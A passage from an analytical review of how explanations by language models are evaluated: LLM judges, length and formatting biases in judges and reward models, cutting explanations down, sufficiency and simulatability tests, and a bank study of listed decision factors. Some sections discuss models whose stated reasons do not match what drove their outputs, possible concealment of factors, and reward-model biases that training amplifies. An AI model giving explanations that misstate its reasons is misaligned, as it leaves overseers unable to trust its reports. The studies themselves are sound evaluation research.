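Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria but not on brevity. People also disagreed with each other about brevity, and no explanation received the same verdict from all 12.

However, a judge that awarded every point without reading anything would have agreed with people slightly more often than the average LLM judge did on each of the four criteria. Its agreement would equal the rate at which people awarded the point, which was 91.0 per cent for problem identification and 78.1 per cent for the causal chain. Grok did award the actionability point every time, and it agreed with people 90.3 per cent of the time. The 24 explanations all came from GPT-5 mini with the full context, and people thought most of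 them were good, so the check provides little evidence about whether the judges can recognise a bad one.

Two of the study's average scores also don't match. GPT-5 mini's grades for these 24 explanations add up to about 3.5 points per explanation on the four judged criteria alone. In the main experiment, its full-context explanations averaged 1.36 points out of six. The user study covered eight of the 12 bugs, but even if the other four had scored zero, the average should have been about 2.3. The paper does not explain the difference.

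### Whether better scores went with better repairs

After explaining a bug, the model tried to fix it with the explanation added to its prompt. A repair succeeded if the test that had originally failed now passed. The researchers sorted the explanations by score and compared the top and bottom quarters. These are the results for explanations based on three pieces of evidence:

| Model | Repaired with no explanation | With lowest-scoring explanations | With highest-scoring explanations |
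|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |

A bad explanation seems to have been worse than none for DeepSeek, and perhaps for Grok, although the figures without an explanation come from only 36 attempts per model. The score clearly helps predict whether a repair will work, but some of the gap could come from the bugs themselves, because a model may find an easy bug easier both to explain and to fix.

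Porbeck and colleagues report that problem identification, the causal chain and actionability were more closely related to successful repairs than readability, grounding and brevity were. This is a good reason to weight the six criteria differently, and they list their unweighted sum as a limitation.

### Two ways to score five out of six

Suppose one explanation lacks the causal chain but is otherwise perfect, and another is perfect except that it is too long:

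| Criterion | No causal chain | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 1 | 1 |
| Problem identification | 1 | 1 |
| Causal chain | 0 | 1 |
| Actionability | 1 | 1 |
| Grounding | 1 | 1 |
| Brevity | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

A developer who picks explanations by their total has no reason to prefer the one that says how the fault led to the failure.

Doubling the weights of problem identification, the causal chain and actionability puts the long explanation ahead of the one without a causal chain, with 8 points to 7 out of a possible 9. But good presentation can still make up for a missing chain. An explanation that meets all three double-weighted criteria, but is hard to read, is too long and has too few code references, gets only 6. If every other criterion counts once, the causal chain needs a weight above 3 to prevent this, because readability, grounding and brevity can together add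 3 points.

A simpler, pass-or-fail rule rejects any explanation without a causal chain and uses brevity only to choose among the rest. But passing then depends on one judgement, and these judges are more lenient about it than people are. They awarded the causal-chain point 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for people, so in at least 15 of every 100 comparisons the judge would have passed an explanation that the person rejected.

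Neither change would help the pump's operator. Consider the explanation "Vibration reading V is above limit L and will damage the bearing, so stop the pump and tighten its mounting." With its two references to readings, it could plausibly earn all six points even though it omits the bearing temperature, because one causal chain can be coherent when a second is missing. Adding the temperature could not then raise the score, and would lower it if the judge found the result too long.

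### Long explanations that taught people nothing

The opposite pressure appeared in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, where Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people how to find the one broken gate in an electrical circuit. The learner has to choose which point to test first, and the best test splits the possible faults as evenly as it can. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields only 0.54. This strategy of choosing the most informative observation is called active learning.

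A logic-based program learned the strategy, and language models turned the program's output into plain English. Three LLM judges, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, then graded the explanations from 1 to 10. Their prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also included the writing instructions, which called for a "clear and concise explanation", but conciseness does not seem to have affected the grades much. In two other teaching tasks, the judges rated the model-written explanations above compact, hand-made templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies.

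The researchers picked three highly rated explanations, one per lesson, after checking them for errors, and ran an experiment with 144 people. Forty studied without explanations, 62 got the model-written ones and 42 got short texts by experts. Everyone then chose the first test to run on each of 15 new problems about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. Their score was the information their chosen tests gained, relative to the best test available.

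The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). So the model-written explanations did not measurably help, and neither did the expert texts for the participants as a whole.

The expert texts did seem to help some people. Among the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem, those with expert texts scored higher on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046) and those with model-written explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, about one standard deviation. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and it divides 56 people among three groups, so the result needs replicating.

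In the text for the last lesson, the expert used 38 words to tell learners to compare the two groups that each test creates and to choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The model-written version contains the same rule, but it takes more than 300 words and introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder". Ai and colleagues think the extra complexity required more effort from learners than it saved them.

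In the study, an explanation could get high grades without helping readers learn, or even being accurate. One that relied on a false assumption about circuits received 8, 6 and 9 from the three judges. The study doesn't show that the judges would have ranked the expert texts lower, because they used those texts as reference answers rather than grading them as competitors.

### Wordier explanations of driving

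People sometimes reward length too. In a study by Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained in their own words what a particular car had done. Another 382 people rated 986 of these explanations, with five to seven ratings for each. Explanations with more words received higher ratings on average (p < 0.001).

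The definition of quality probably contributed to this. Quality was the average of three ratings of whether the explanation was satisfying, had sufficient detail and seemed complete. The last two come close to measuring whether there was enough text.

But the longer explanations may have deserved their higher ratings. In one scene, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians. "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" got 2 out of 5, while a 43-word explanation that mentioned both the pedestrians and the sharp turn got 4.78. Across the dataset, explanations that seemed to name more causes got better ratings. Nobody varied length while keeping the content the same. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that many short explanations were low-effort.

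Counterfactual explanations, which describe how the scene would have to differ for the car to act differently, were the longest on average but got the lowest ratings, so length alone was not enough to earn a high rating either.

The ratings for "satisfying", "sufficient detail" and "seems complete" were so closely correlated (above 0.8 for every pair) that the researchers merged them. This is a problem for designers who hope to measure completeness by asking readers, because a reader's impression that nothing is missing is hard to tell apart from general approval.

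### Length preference in judges and reward models

LLM judges have a reputation for preferring long answers, but the newer evidence is mixed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

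| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude appeared to prefer the concise version, but only by a margin of six pairs out of 50. None of these models is current. One of the paper's summary claims, that every judge preferred the concise version, contradicts its results.

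Soumik found a much stronger preference for formatting. When the content was the same, four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose (scores between +0.40 and +0.76). The model-written lessons in the circuit study had headings and numbered steps, so formatting may explain some of their high grades.

Judges can also mistake the amount of information for correctness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32 per cent of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs from 32 to 50 per cent, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. An explanation that lists many factors could benefit from the same mistake, whether or not those factors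 affected the decision.

A length preference doesn't always affect the final result. The judges in *AudioJudge* (2025) preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equally, but this hardly changed the ranking of the competing systems because it mainly affected close calls. Choosing between two versions of the same explanation will often be a close call, so a length preference could matter more there.

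The preference matters more when it becomes part of training. Developers train chatbots using scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. If the reward model gives long answers slightly higher scores, training can amplify that preference. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), this kind of training doubled the average answer length of the model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments).

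Some newer reward models have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). An older model was much better at picking the correct answer when that answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were worse at picking the correct answer when it was verbose, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer instead.

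### What happens when developers correct for length

The simplest correction is to subtract points for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this while training a 3-billion-parameter model. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

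Lamparth and colleagues argue that training pressure shifted from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to score highly. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

More selective corrections look better so far. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on verbose and concise correct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it before the model computed its score. In the older reward model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across all five models on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* instead rescaled the reward during training. Qwen3-8B's answers stayed at 1,178 tokens while its score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2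 to 92.8. That benchmark uses an LLM judge, so the gain may partly reflect the judge's other preferences.

### Why neither preference measures completeness

Scoring encourages brevity when it awards a point for being short, deducts points for each token or, like the phi score, penalises mentions of factors that made no difference. It encourages length when the criteria include depth and detail, when readers judge whether an explanation seems complete, or when a reward model has learned to score longer answers higher because people tend to choose them. The direction can differ between judges and between reward models, so developers have to measure it for the grader they use.

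A grader can't assess causal completeness without knowing which factors influenced the decision, and adding "completeness" to a judge's rubric doesn't provide that knowledge. Soumik tested a rubric that included this criterion, but a judge that sees only a question and two answers can at most assess whether an answer looks complete.

The repair test in the debugging study comes closest to checking whether an explanation includes every cause, because a fix that removes only one of two independent faults should still fail. Similarly, tightening the pump's mounting left the advice unchanged. An LLM judge that reads only "vibration is high" cannot detect that the explanation omits the bearing, even if the explanation includes three more sentences about vibration.

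## How far an explanation can be cut before it stops supporting the answer

Researchers can shorten an explanation step by step and check when it stops supporting the answer, instead of asking graders whether it is too long. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) had seven language models explain their answers to science questions and then rewrite each explanation at nine shorter lengths. A small model then tried to answer the questions using each version. Some models' explanations still helped after losing 90 per cent of their words. But an explanation can lead a reader to the correct answer without showing why the model chose it, so two other tests from 2026 compare explanations with the model's behaviour on other inputs.

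### The information bottleneck

The experiment builds on the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and Z the explanation. The best explanation is the one that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β × I(X;Z)

The first term, the mutual information between Z and Y, measures how much the explanation reduces uncertainty about the answer. With four equally likely options, an explanation that settles the answer provides 2 bits, and one that rules out two options provides 1 bit. The second term measures how much information from the question the explanation retains, whether or not the answer depends on it. The number β is the penalty for each bit retained.

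Suppose a long explanation provides 2 bits about the answer and retains 10 bits of the question, while a short one provides 1 bit and retains 4. The long one scores 2 − 10β and the short one 1 − 4β, so the long one scores higher only if β is below 1/6. The formula therefore can't determine an ideal length without a value for β. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak test a range of lengths instead of choosing one.

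They also can't compute the two terms, because commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities. They replace the first term with the probability that another model assigns to the correct answer after reading the explanation, and the second with the explanation's length. Length is a loose substitute, since filler adds words without carrying over anything from the question.

### Cutting up to 90 per cent

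The 2,590 questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option grade-school science questions. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak also translated them into Persian, for which models have less training text. They picked seven inexpensive models because ten versions of every explanation would have cost a lot with better ones. None is close to today's strongest models.

Each model gave an answer and explained it, then rewrote the explanation to be at least 10 per cent shorter, at least 20 per cent shorter, and so on up to 90 per cent. A 50-word explanation had to fit into 40 words at the 20 per cent cut and 5 words at the 90 per cent cut. The models wrote each version afresh instead of cutting off the end of a longer one.

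One small model, Qwen3 1.7B, scored all the versions. It received the question, the explanation and the options, followed by "The answer is". A program added up the log-probabilities of the words in each option and converted the four totals into probabilities that sum to 100 per cent. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak use the probability of the correct option as the explanation's score and call it "sufficiency", whereas a sufficient factor preserves the model's own decision. They also report accuracy, apparently the share of questions on which the scorer picked the correct option.

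An explanation that ends with "so the answer is C" would make the test pointless, so a program replaced option letters and word-for-word copies of the options with a mask symbol. The program doesn't catch paraphrases, such as "the water evaporates" when the correct option is "evaporation", so a five-word explanation may be little more than the answer in other words. Masking may also remove the only useful word of the five.

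### What the scorer knew already

The scorer did well with no explanation at all, as the first row shows. The other rows are for full-length explanations:

| Explaining model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Persian | Mean probability, English | Mean probability, Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.17% | 47.85% | 80.71% | 72.82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90.74% | 80.24% | 87.32% | 76.60% |
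| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.00% | 75.04% | 86.18% | 71.63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.77% | 82.06% | 85.74% | 78.08% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.76% | 79.62% | 86.76% | 75.81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.34% | 82.60% | 86.18% | 79.18% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.20% | 78.38% | 83.05% | 74.77% |
| Command R | 85.00% | 69.23% | 81.81% | 66.12% |

In English, explanations could raise the scorer's accuracy by at most 28.8 points and its mean probability by at most 19.3. DeepSeek's explanations raised them by 19.6 and 6.6 points, about two-thirds and one-third of the possible gains. With Command R's explanations, the mean probability was 81.81 per cent, only 1.1 points higher than with no explanation.

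The baseline also matters when interpreting the results for shortened explanations. If the scorer can answer most questions without help, even an empty explanation will appear to support most answers. A test that used only the questions the scorer gets wrong without help would be more sensitive, but Zahedzadeh and Bahrak average over all questions.

### Which explanations survived

Accuracy and probability both fell as the explanations got shorter. In English, explanations by DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini still gave an accuracy above 84 per cent at the 90 per cent cut, keeping about two-thirds or more of their advantage over no explanation. With explanations by Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small, accuracy dropped below 75 per cent, less than 4 points above the no-explanation baseline. At full length, all four models had been within 1.4 points of each other, so accuracy with the full explanations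 was a poor guide to accuracy with the shortened ones.

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak suggest that some of this difference may come from how well the models follow instructions. The paper treats the requested cut as the actual one, so a model that wrote 12 words when asked for 5 would seem to withstand cutting unusually well.

In Persian, full explanations raised accuracy by 21 to 35 points, but shortening them did more damage than in English. Gemini and Claude held up best, with mean probabilities above 66 per cent at the 90 per cent cut. The scorer's mean probability without any explanation was 72.82 per cent, so if the two models' means were close to 66, their shortest explanations were worse than none. Even with full explanations from Command R and Mistral, the mean probability was below that baseline, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model's explanations improved both scores.

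The Persian baseline may be wrong, though. When the scorer picks a wrong option, the correct one has a probability of at most 50 per cent. With an accuracy of 47.85 per cent, the mean probability of the correct option therefore can't exceed 47.85 + 52.15/2, or 73.9 per cent. To reach a mean of 72.82 per cent, the scorer would have to give the correct option a probability near 100 per cent whenever it is right and near 50 per cent whenever it is wrong. The two figures seem more likely to come from different calculations, so comparing accuracy is probably safer than comparing probabilities, perhaps in English as well.

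Zahedzadeh and Bahrak also used a separate model to measure how similar each rewrite was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 1. Even when the similarity was 0.85 or higher, the scorer's probability for the correct answer could drop noticeably. They suspect that the rewrites had lost structural and causal cues. A person who finds that a short version means roughly the same as a long one could miss such a loss.

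### Supporting an answer without explaining it

The main objection to this experiment is that Y is the correct answer rather than the model's answer. Suppose the correct option is A, and a model chooses B and honestly explains why. Its explanation will probably lead the scorer to favor B and so get a low score. An explanation that argued for A would score better, although it has nothing to do with the model's decision.

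One could score an explanation by how well it supports the model's own answer instead of the correct one, but a good argument for an answer may not be the reason the model gave it. A model that has memorized a question from its training data can add a textbook justification, and the scorer can't distinguish that justification from the actual reason.

In the pump example, "vibration is high" supports the advice to stop the pump about as well as the full fifteen-word explanation does. A scorer would therefore approve the cut, even though it removes the bearing temperature and the standby. The experiment is useful for learning how much text it takes to justify an answer, which matters to a developer who pays for every word a model writes. Testing whether the text describes the decision requires changing the input and observing what the model does.

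### Whether an explanation fixes the output

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test whether an explanation is sufficient to determine a model's output. They begin with a simpler kind of explanation, which highlights part of the input. The highlighted part is sufficient if the output stays the same whatever the rest of the input contains. A free-text explanation doesn't pick out a part of the input to hold constant, so they consider all inputs that could have the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the model gives the same output for all of them.

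Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs one considers. Four combinations of readings fit the explanation "vibration is high", because the bearing can be hot or cool and the standby available or not. The advice is to stop in the two cases with a standby and to keep running in the two without. The explanation is therefore sufficient at a plant where a standby is always available, but not at one where the standby sometimes breaks down. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's output varies among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

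A tester therefore has to say which inputs count. Nguyen and colleagues let the model decide, and call the resulting standard self-consistent sufficiency. Nguyen and colleagues measure it with a score named SCSuff, in five steps:

1. The model receives an input and a task, for example a patient's record and a request for a diagnosis, and the tester records the probabilities of its possible outputs.
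2. A second prompt asks the model to explain its output.
3. A third prompt gives the model this explanation and asks it to write alternative inputs that would fit it.
4. The model performs the original task on each alternative input.
5. The tester compares the new output probabilities with the original ones. The more they differ, the less the explanation fixes the output.

Suppose a patient's record lists high cholesterol and an irregular heartbeat, and a model predicts respiratory failure "because of the irregular heartbeat". The model then generates other hypothetical patients with an irregular heartbeat and makes a prediction for each. If it predicts respiratory failure for only some of them, the irregular heartbeat alone can't have determined the original prediction.

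A test that adds a word or hint to the input can detect only the influence of that addition. SCSuff requires no such addition, and its results agreed with those of the targeted tests where both could be used.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the explanations were generally insufficient. They regard their test as a favourable setting, presumably because the model itself decides which inputs fit its explanation, so nobody else can misread it. SCSuff was only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how spread out its output probabilities were. An earlier version of the paper, *Sufficiency is Relative*, called it uncorrelated with size and accuracy. Larger or more accurate models therefore probably won't solve the problem by themselves. However, the researchers could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal activity at the last word, so developers may eventually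 be able to flag weak explanations without creating alternative inputs for each one.

Most everyday explanations would probably fail this test, so an insufficient explanation isn't necessarily dishonest. Anyone who assumes the weather is hot will accept "because he is in Malta" as the reason Bert is wearing shorts, but that reason doesn't determine what he wears there in January.

Passing the test doesn't make an explanation good, either. A word-for-word copy of the input is sufficient because only one input fits it, so the test alone doesn't discourage length. An explanation can also pass without being causally complete. "Vibration is high and a standby is available" always leads to a stop, but it omits the bearing. If a model writes alternatives very similar to the original input, it will tend to produce the same output each time, which makes its explanation look more sufficient than it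 is.

### Whether an explanation helps with prediction

Simulatability is a less demanding standard. An explanation meets it to the extent that it helps a reader predict what the model will do on related inputs. Mayne and colleagues measured this when they had other language models predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. They used 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. These are the results for five of the 18 models:

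| Model | Correct predictions without explanation | With explanation | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Even a perfect predictor would fall short of 100 per cent of the possible improvement, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated this limit for two of the models, at 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations reached 35.6 and 34.9 per cent respectively, so inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall.

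The averages don't show how widely the share varied between subjects. It was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas, where explanations by Gemma 3 12B made the predictions clearly worse (−30.4 per cent).

Little of the improvement seems to come from the model's knowledge of itself. Explanations of the same answer by other models, which had no access to the decision, were only slightly less useful. With them, the share fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family, the largest drop among the five families, so about nine-tenths of the benefit remained. The drop is still evidence of some self-knowledge, since it was statistically reliable in every family, but a predictor seems to benefit from almost any sensible argument for the answer.

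One reason may be that the predictors predicted a change too often. When a model had given the same answer to both cases, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time. Giving them the explanation reduced this error by roughly a third to a half. The two strongest predictors, which made this error least often, gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

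### People gained confidence but little accuracy

The readers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each reader saw a question and a model's answer, then guessed how the model would answer a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

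Hong and Roth created the follow-up questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a set. The other four sets came from changes to the original question: replacing a key term, swapping a word like "all" for "some", adding background facts, or overturning an assumption.

The 28 volunteers read explanations by GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 100 questions of each type, the gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct guesses out of 700. Accuracy rose most for follow-ups with added facts (from 76 to 82 per cent) and fell slightly for those written by GPT-3.5 (from 56 to 54 per cent). The overall gain is too small to show that the explanations helped at all, especially as volunteers always saw the explanation at their second attempt. This gain in accuracy does little to justify the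 much larger rise in confidence.

The volunteers' notes suggest when an explanation is useful. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a reader correctly inferred that the model would not say lunch was guaranteed for everyone. The explanation helped because the eligibility criterion also applied to the follow-up question. Another explanation said a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". When the follow-up changed a condition, the reader could not tell whether the model would give the same answer. Some explanations misled readers. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a reader to expect that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

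Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker LLM judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the judge's guesses matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, and random yes-or-no guesses would match half the time. The large gains by LLM readers, including those Mayne and colleagues found, may therefore not carry over to human operators.

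Hong and Roth also compared step-by-step reasoning with justifications written after the answer. The weaker judge gained 30.2 points from the reasoning and 31.5 from the justifications, while the stronger judge gained 14.9 and 15.6. Writing out the steps brought no additional benefit. This offers a little evidence about length, though the researchers did not control the length of either kind of explanation.

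### How an explanation can be insufficient and still help

It may seem contradictory that explanations are generally insufficient and yet improve predictions. But an explanation can reduce a reader's uncertainty without removing it. The pump shows how. All three conditions held when the model advised a stop, and its explanation was "vibration is high". As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, we can look at the cases that differ in one or two conditions:

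| Vibration | Bearing temperature | Standby pump | Actual advice | Guess based on "vibration is high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | high | available | stop | keep running (wrong) |
| high | normal | available | stop | stop |
| high | high | unavailable | keep running | stop (wrong) |
| normal | normal | available | keep running | keep running |
| normal | high | unavailable | keep running | keep running |
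| high | normal | unavailable | keep running | stop (wrong) |

A reader who has no explanation and assumes the advice is always the same guesses "stop" in all six cases and is right twice. With the explanation, the reader is right three times. This is a gain of one out of a possible four, or 25 per cent, which is within the range that Mayne and colleagues measured. Yet the explanation is insufficient, because the advice varies among the cases with high vibration.

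The gain also depends on the reader. Someone who tossed a coin for each case would get three right on average, so the explanation would add nothing.

The real results are consistent with this. Even the best score, 36.5 per cent, is little more than a third of the possible improvement, and an explanation that determined the output should have scored much higher. Mayne and colleagues also used real records, while Nguyen and colleagues used inputs that the models generated. By Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, the same explanation could be sufficient for one set of inputs but not the other.

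None of these researchers both shortened explanations and measured how well readers could still predict the model from them. In the pump example, the fifteen-word explanation lets a reader predict the advice correctly in all six cases, but the three-word version does so in only three. A scorer that checks only whether the text supports stopping the pump that morning would rate the two almost equally.

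## What a list of three factors leaves out

An operator checking dozens of outputs may get only a short list of reasons for each. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) asked a language model for the four most important features of a credit case, because lenders' explanations typically focus on a few main reasons. Such a list has little wording to grade or cut, so its value depends on whether it names the right factors.

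*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank BNY, tests explanations that list three factors. In one task, a model reads 18 facts about a client, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and recommends one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it scores how risky a message to a chatbot is, from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each message combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, which include profanity, personal data and jailbreak attempts (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules). The 100 clients and 100 messages are all synthetic. With each decision, the model names the three factors that influenced it most, in order, from a fixed list.

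Four of the study's eight models are one model, GPT-5.4, at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Changing a factor, or keeping only that factor

An operator can read a named factor as necessary or as sufficient, so Pawar and colleagues gave each factor two scores. For the necessity score, PN, they changed that factor alone and submitted the altered input three times:

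PN = valid trials in which the output changed / all valid trials

For the sufficiency score, PS, they kept the factor and removed the others, again for three trials:

PS = valid trials in which the output stayed the same / all valid trials

To change a client, they flipped yes-or-no facts, moved numbers to the mirrored position on their scale and swapped text for the alternative with the fewest words in common. To remove a fact, they marked it as unknown, and for messages they deleted passages. The pool of advisers and the ordinary request always stayed in place, so PS measures sufficiency within that context.

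In an invented example, a model recommends an adviser called Reed and lists financial goals, age and investible assets as factors, in that order. It does not mention business ownership.

| Factor | Adviser after changing it | PN | Adviser when only this factor is known | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial goals (named first) | Cole, Cole, Cole | 3/3 | Reed, Reed, Cole | 2/3 |
| Age (named second) | Reed, Reed, Cole | 1/3 | Reed, Cole, Cole | 1/3 |
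| Investible assets (named third) | Cole, Cole, Reed | 2/3 | Cole, Cole, Cole | 0/3 |
| Business ownership (not named) | Cole, Reed, Cole | 2/3 | Cole, Cole, Cole | 0/3 |

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to check the order in which the model named the factors. For three factors without ties, the correlation is 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank)/4. The model's order matches the ranking by sufficiency exactly, so the correlation is 1. The ranking by necessity puts assets before age, so two factors are each one place out and the correlation is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Random orders would average 0.

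They also looked for omissions by comparing the highest-scoring unnamed factor with the lowest-scoring named one. Measured by necessity, business ownership (2/3) scores higher than age (1/3), so the model left out a stronger factor than one it named. Measured by sufficiency, business ownership and assets tie at 0, which does not count as an omission.

### How well the lists matched the decisions

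These are the average correlations between the stated order and the scores:

| Model | Advisers, PN | Advisers, PS | Messages, PN | Messages, PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
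| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

A model would average about 0.35 if it ordered the three factors correctly for 35 per cent of clients and randomly for the rest. The stated order therefore contains some information, but an operator couldn't rely on it for any one client.

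The instructions may have made the task harder by asking for one ranking based on two criteria: whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether the factor alone would determine the outcome. In the adviser task, the two scores often ranked the same three factors differently (average correlations were between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model), so no single order could have matched both scores well.

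Omissions are more serious for an operator who plans to check every factor on the list. In the adviser task, an unnamed factor scored higher than a named one on necessity in 57.6 per cent of responses and on sufficiency in 58.1 per cent. For messages, the figures were 25.8 and 8.9 per cent. The models had fewer chances to leave something out with messages, because a message has at most four risks while a client has 15 unnamed facts. When a message has three risks, a model can name them all and omit none.

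Some of the omissions in the adviser task could be due to chance. If each of the 15 unnamed facts changed the answer one time in ten, and each had three independent trials, there would be a 35 per cent chance that at least one scored 2/3 or more. The researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, which should reduce this problem, but the models were not fully consistent. When the researchers repeated the same adviser question in a preliminary test, 23.5 per cent of the positions in the list changed.

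In the adviser task, even the best choice of three factors would probably have left out some of the causes of many recommendations. The three named factors had a mean necessity of 0.584, and the three highest-scoring unnamed factors had a mean of 0.561. Picking the unnamed factors by score after the fact inflates their mean, but many recommendations probably still depended on six or more facts about the client.

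A longer list might help, though the only evidence is a small pilot in which GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked all the factors for 40 clients and 40 messages. For clients, a factor ranked below third had higher necessity than one of the top three in 55 per cent of responses, even though mean necessity fell from 0.359 for the third factor to 0.208 for the fourth. For messages, mean necessity rose from 0.202 for the third factor to 0.667 for the fourth. The fourth-factor mean probably comes from fewer messages, because some contain only three risks, but a list of three would have left out a risk that often changed the score.

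An operator might worry most about unnamed factors that the model shouldn't be using, such as a client's marital status. The BNY study doesn't examine this, but Mayne and colleagues looked for something similar in their prediction experiments. When the explanations misled every predictor, the changed feature was more often an ordinary one that takes expertise to explain. The relative risk, where 1 means no added risk, was 1.83 for radiation therapy in cancer records. In income records, it was 1.60 for education level and about 1 for race, sex and age. This is some evidence against systematic concealment, at least on that dataset.

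### More reasoning, fewer omissions

GPT-5.4 left out fewer strong factors when it reasoned for longer. The omissions in this table are by sufficiency:

| Reasoning effort | Omissions, advisers | Omissions, messages | Order of advisers' factors, PN | Order of advisers' factors, PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
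| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

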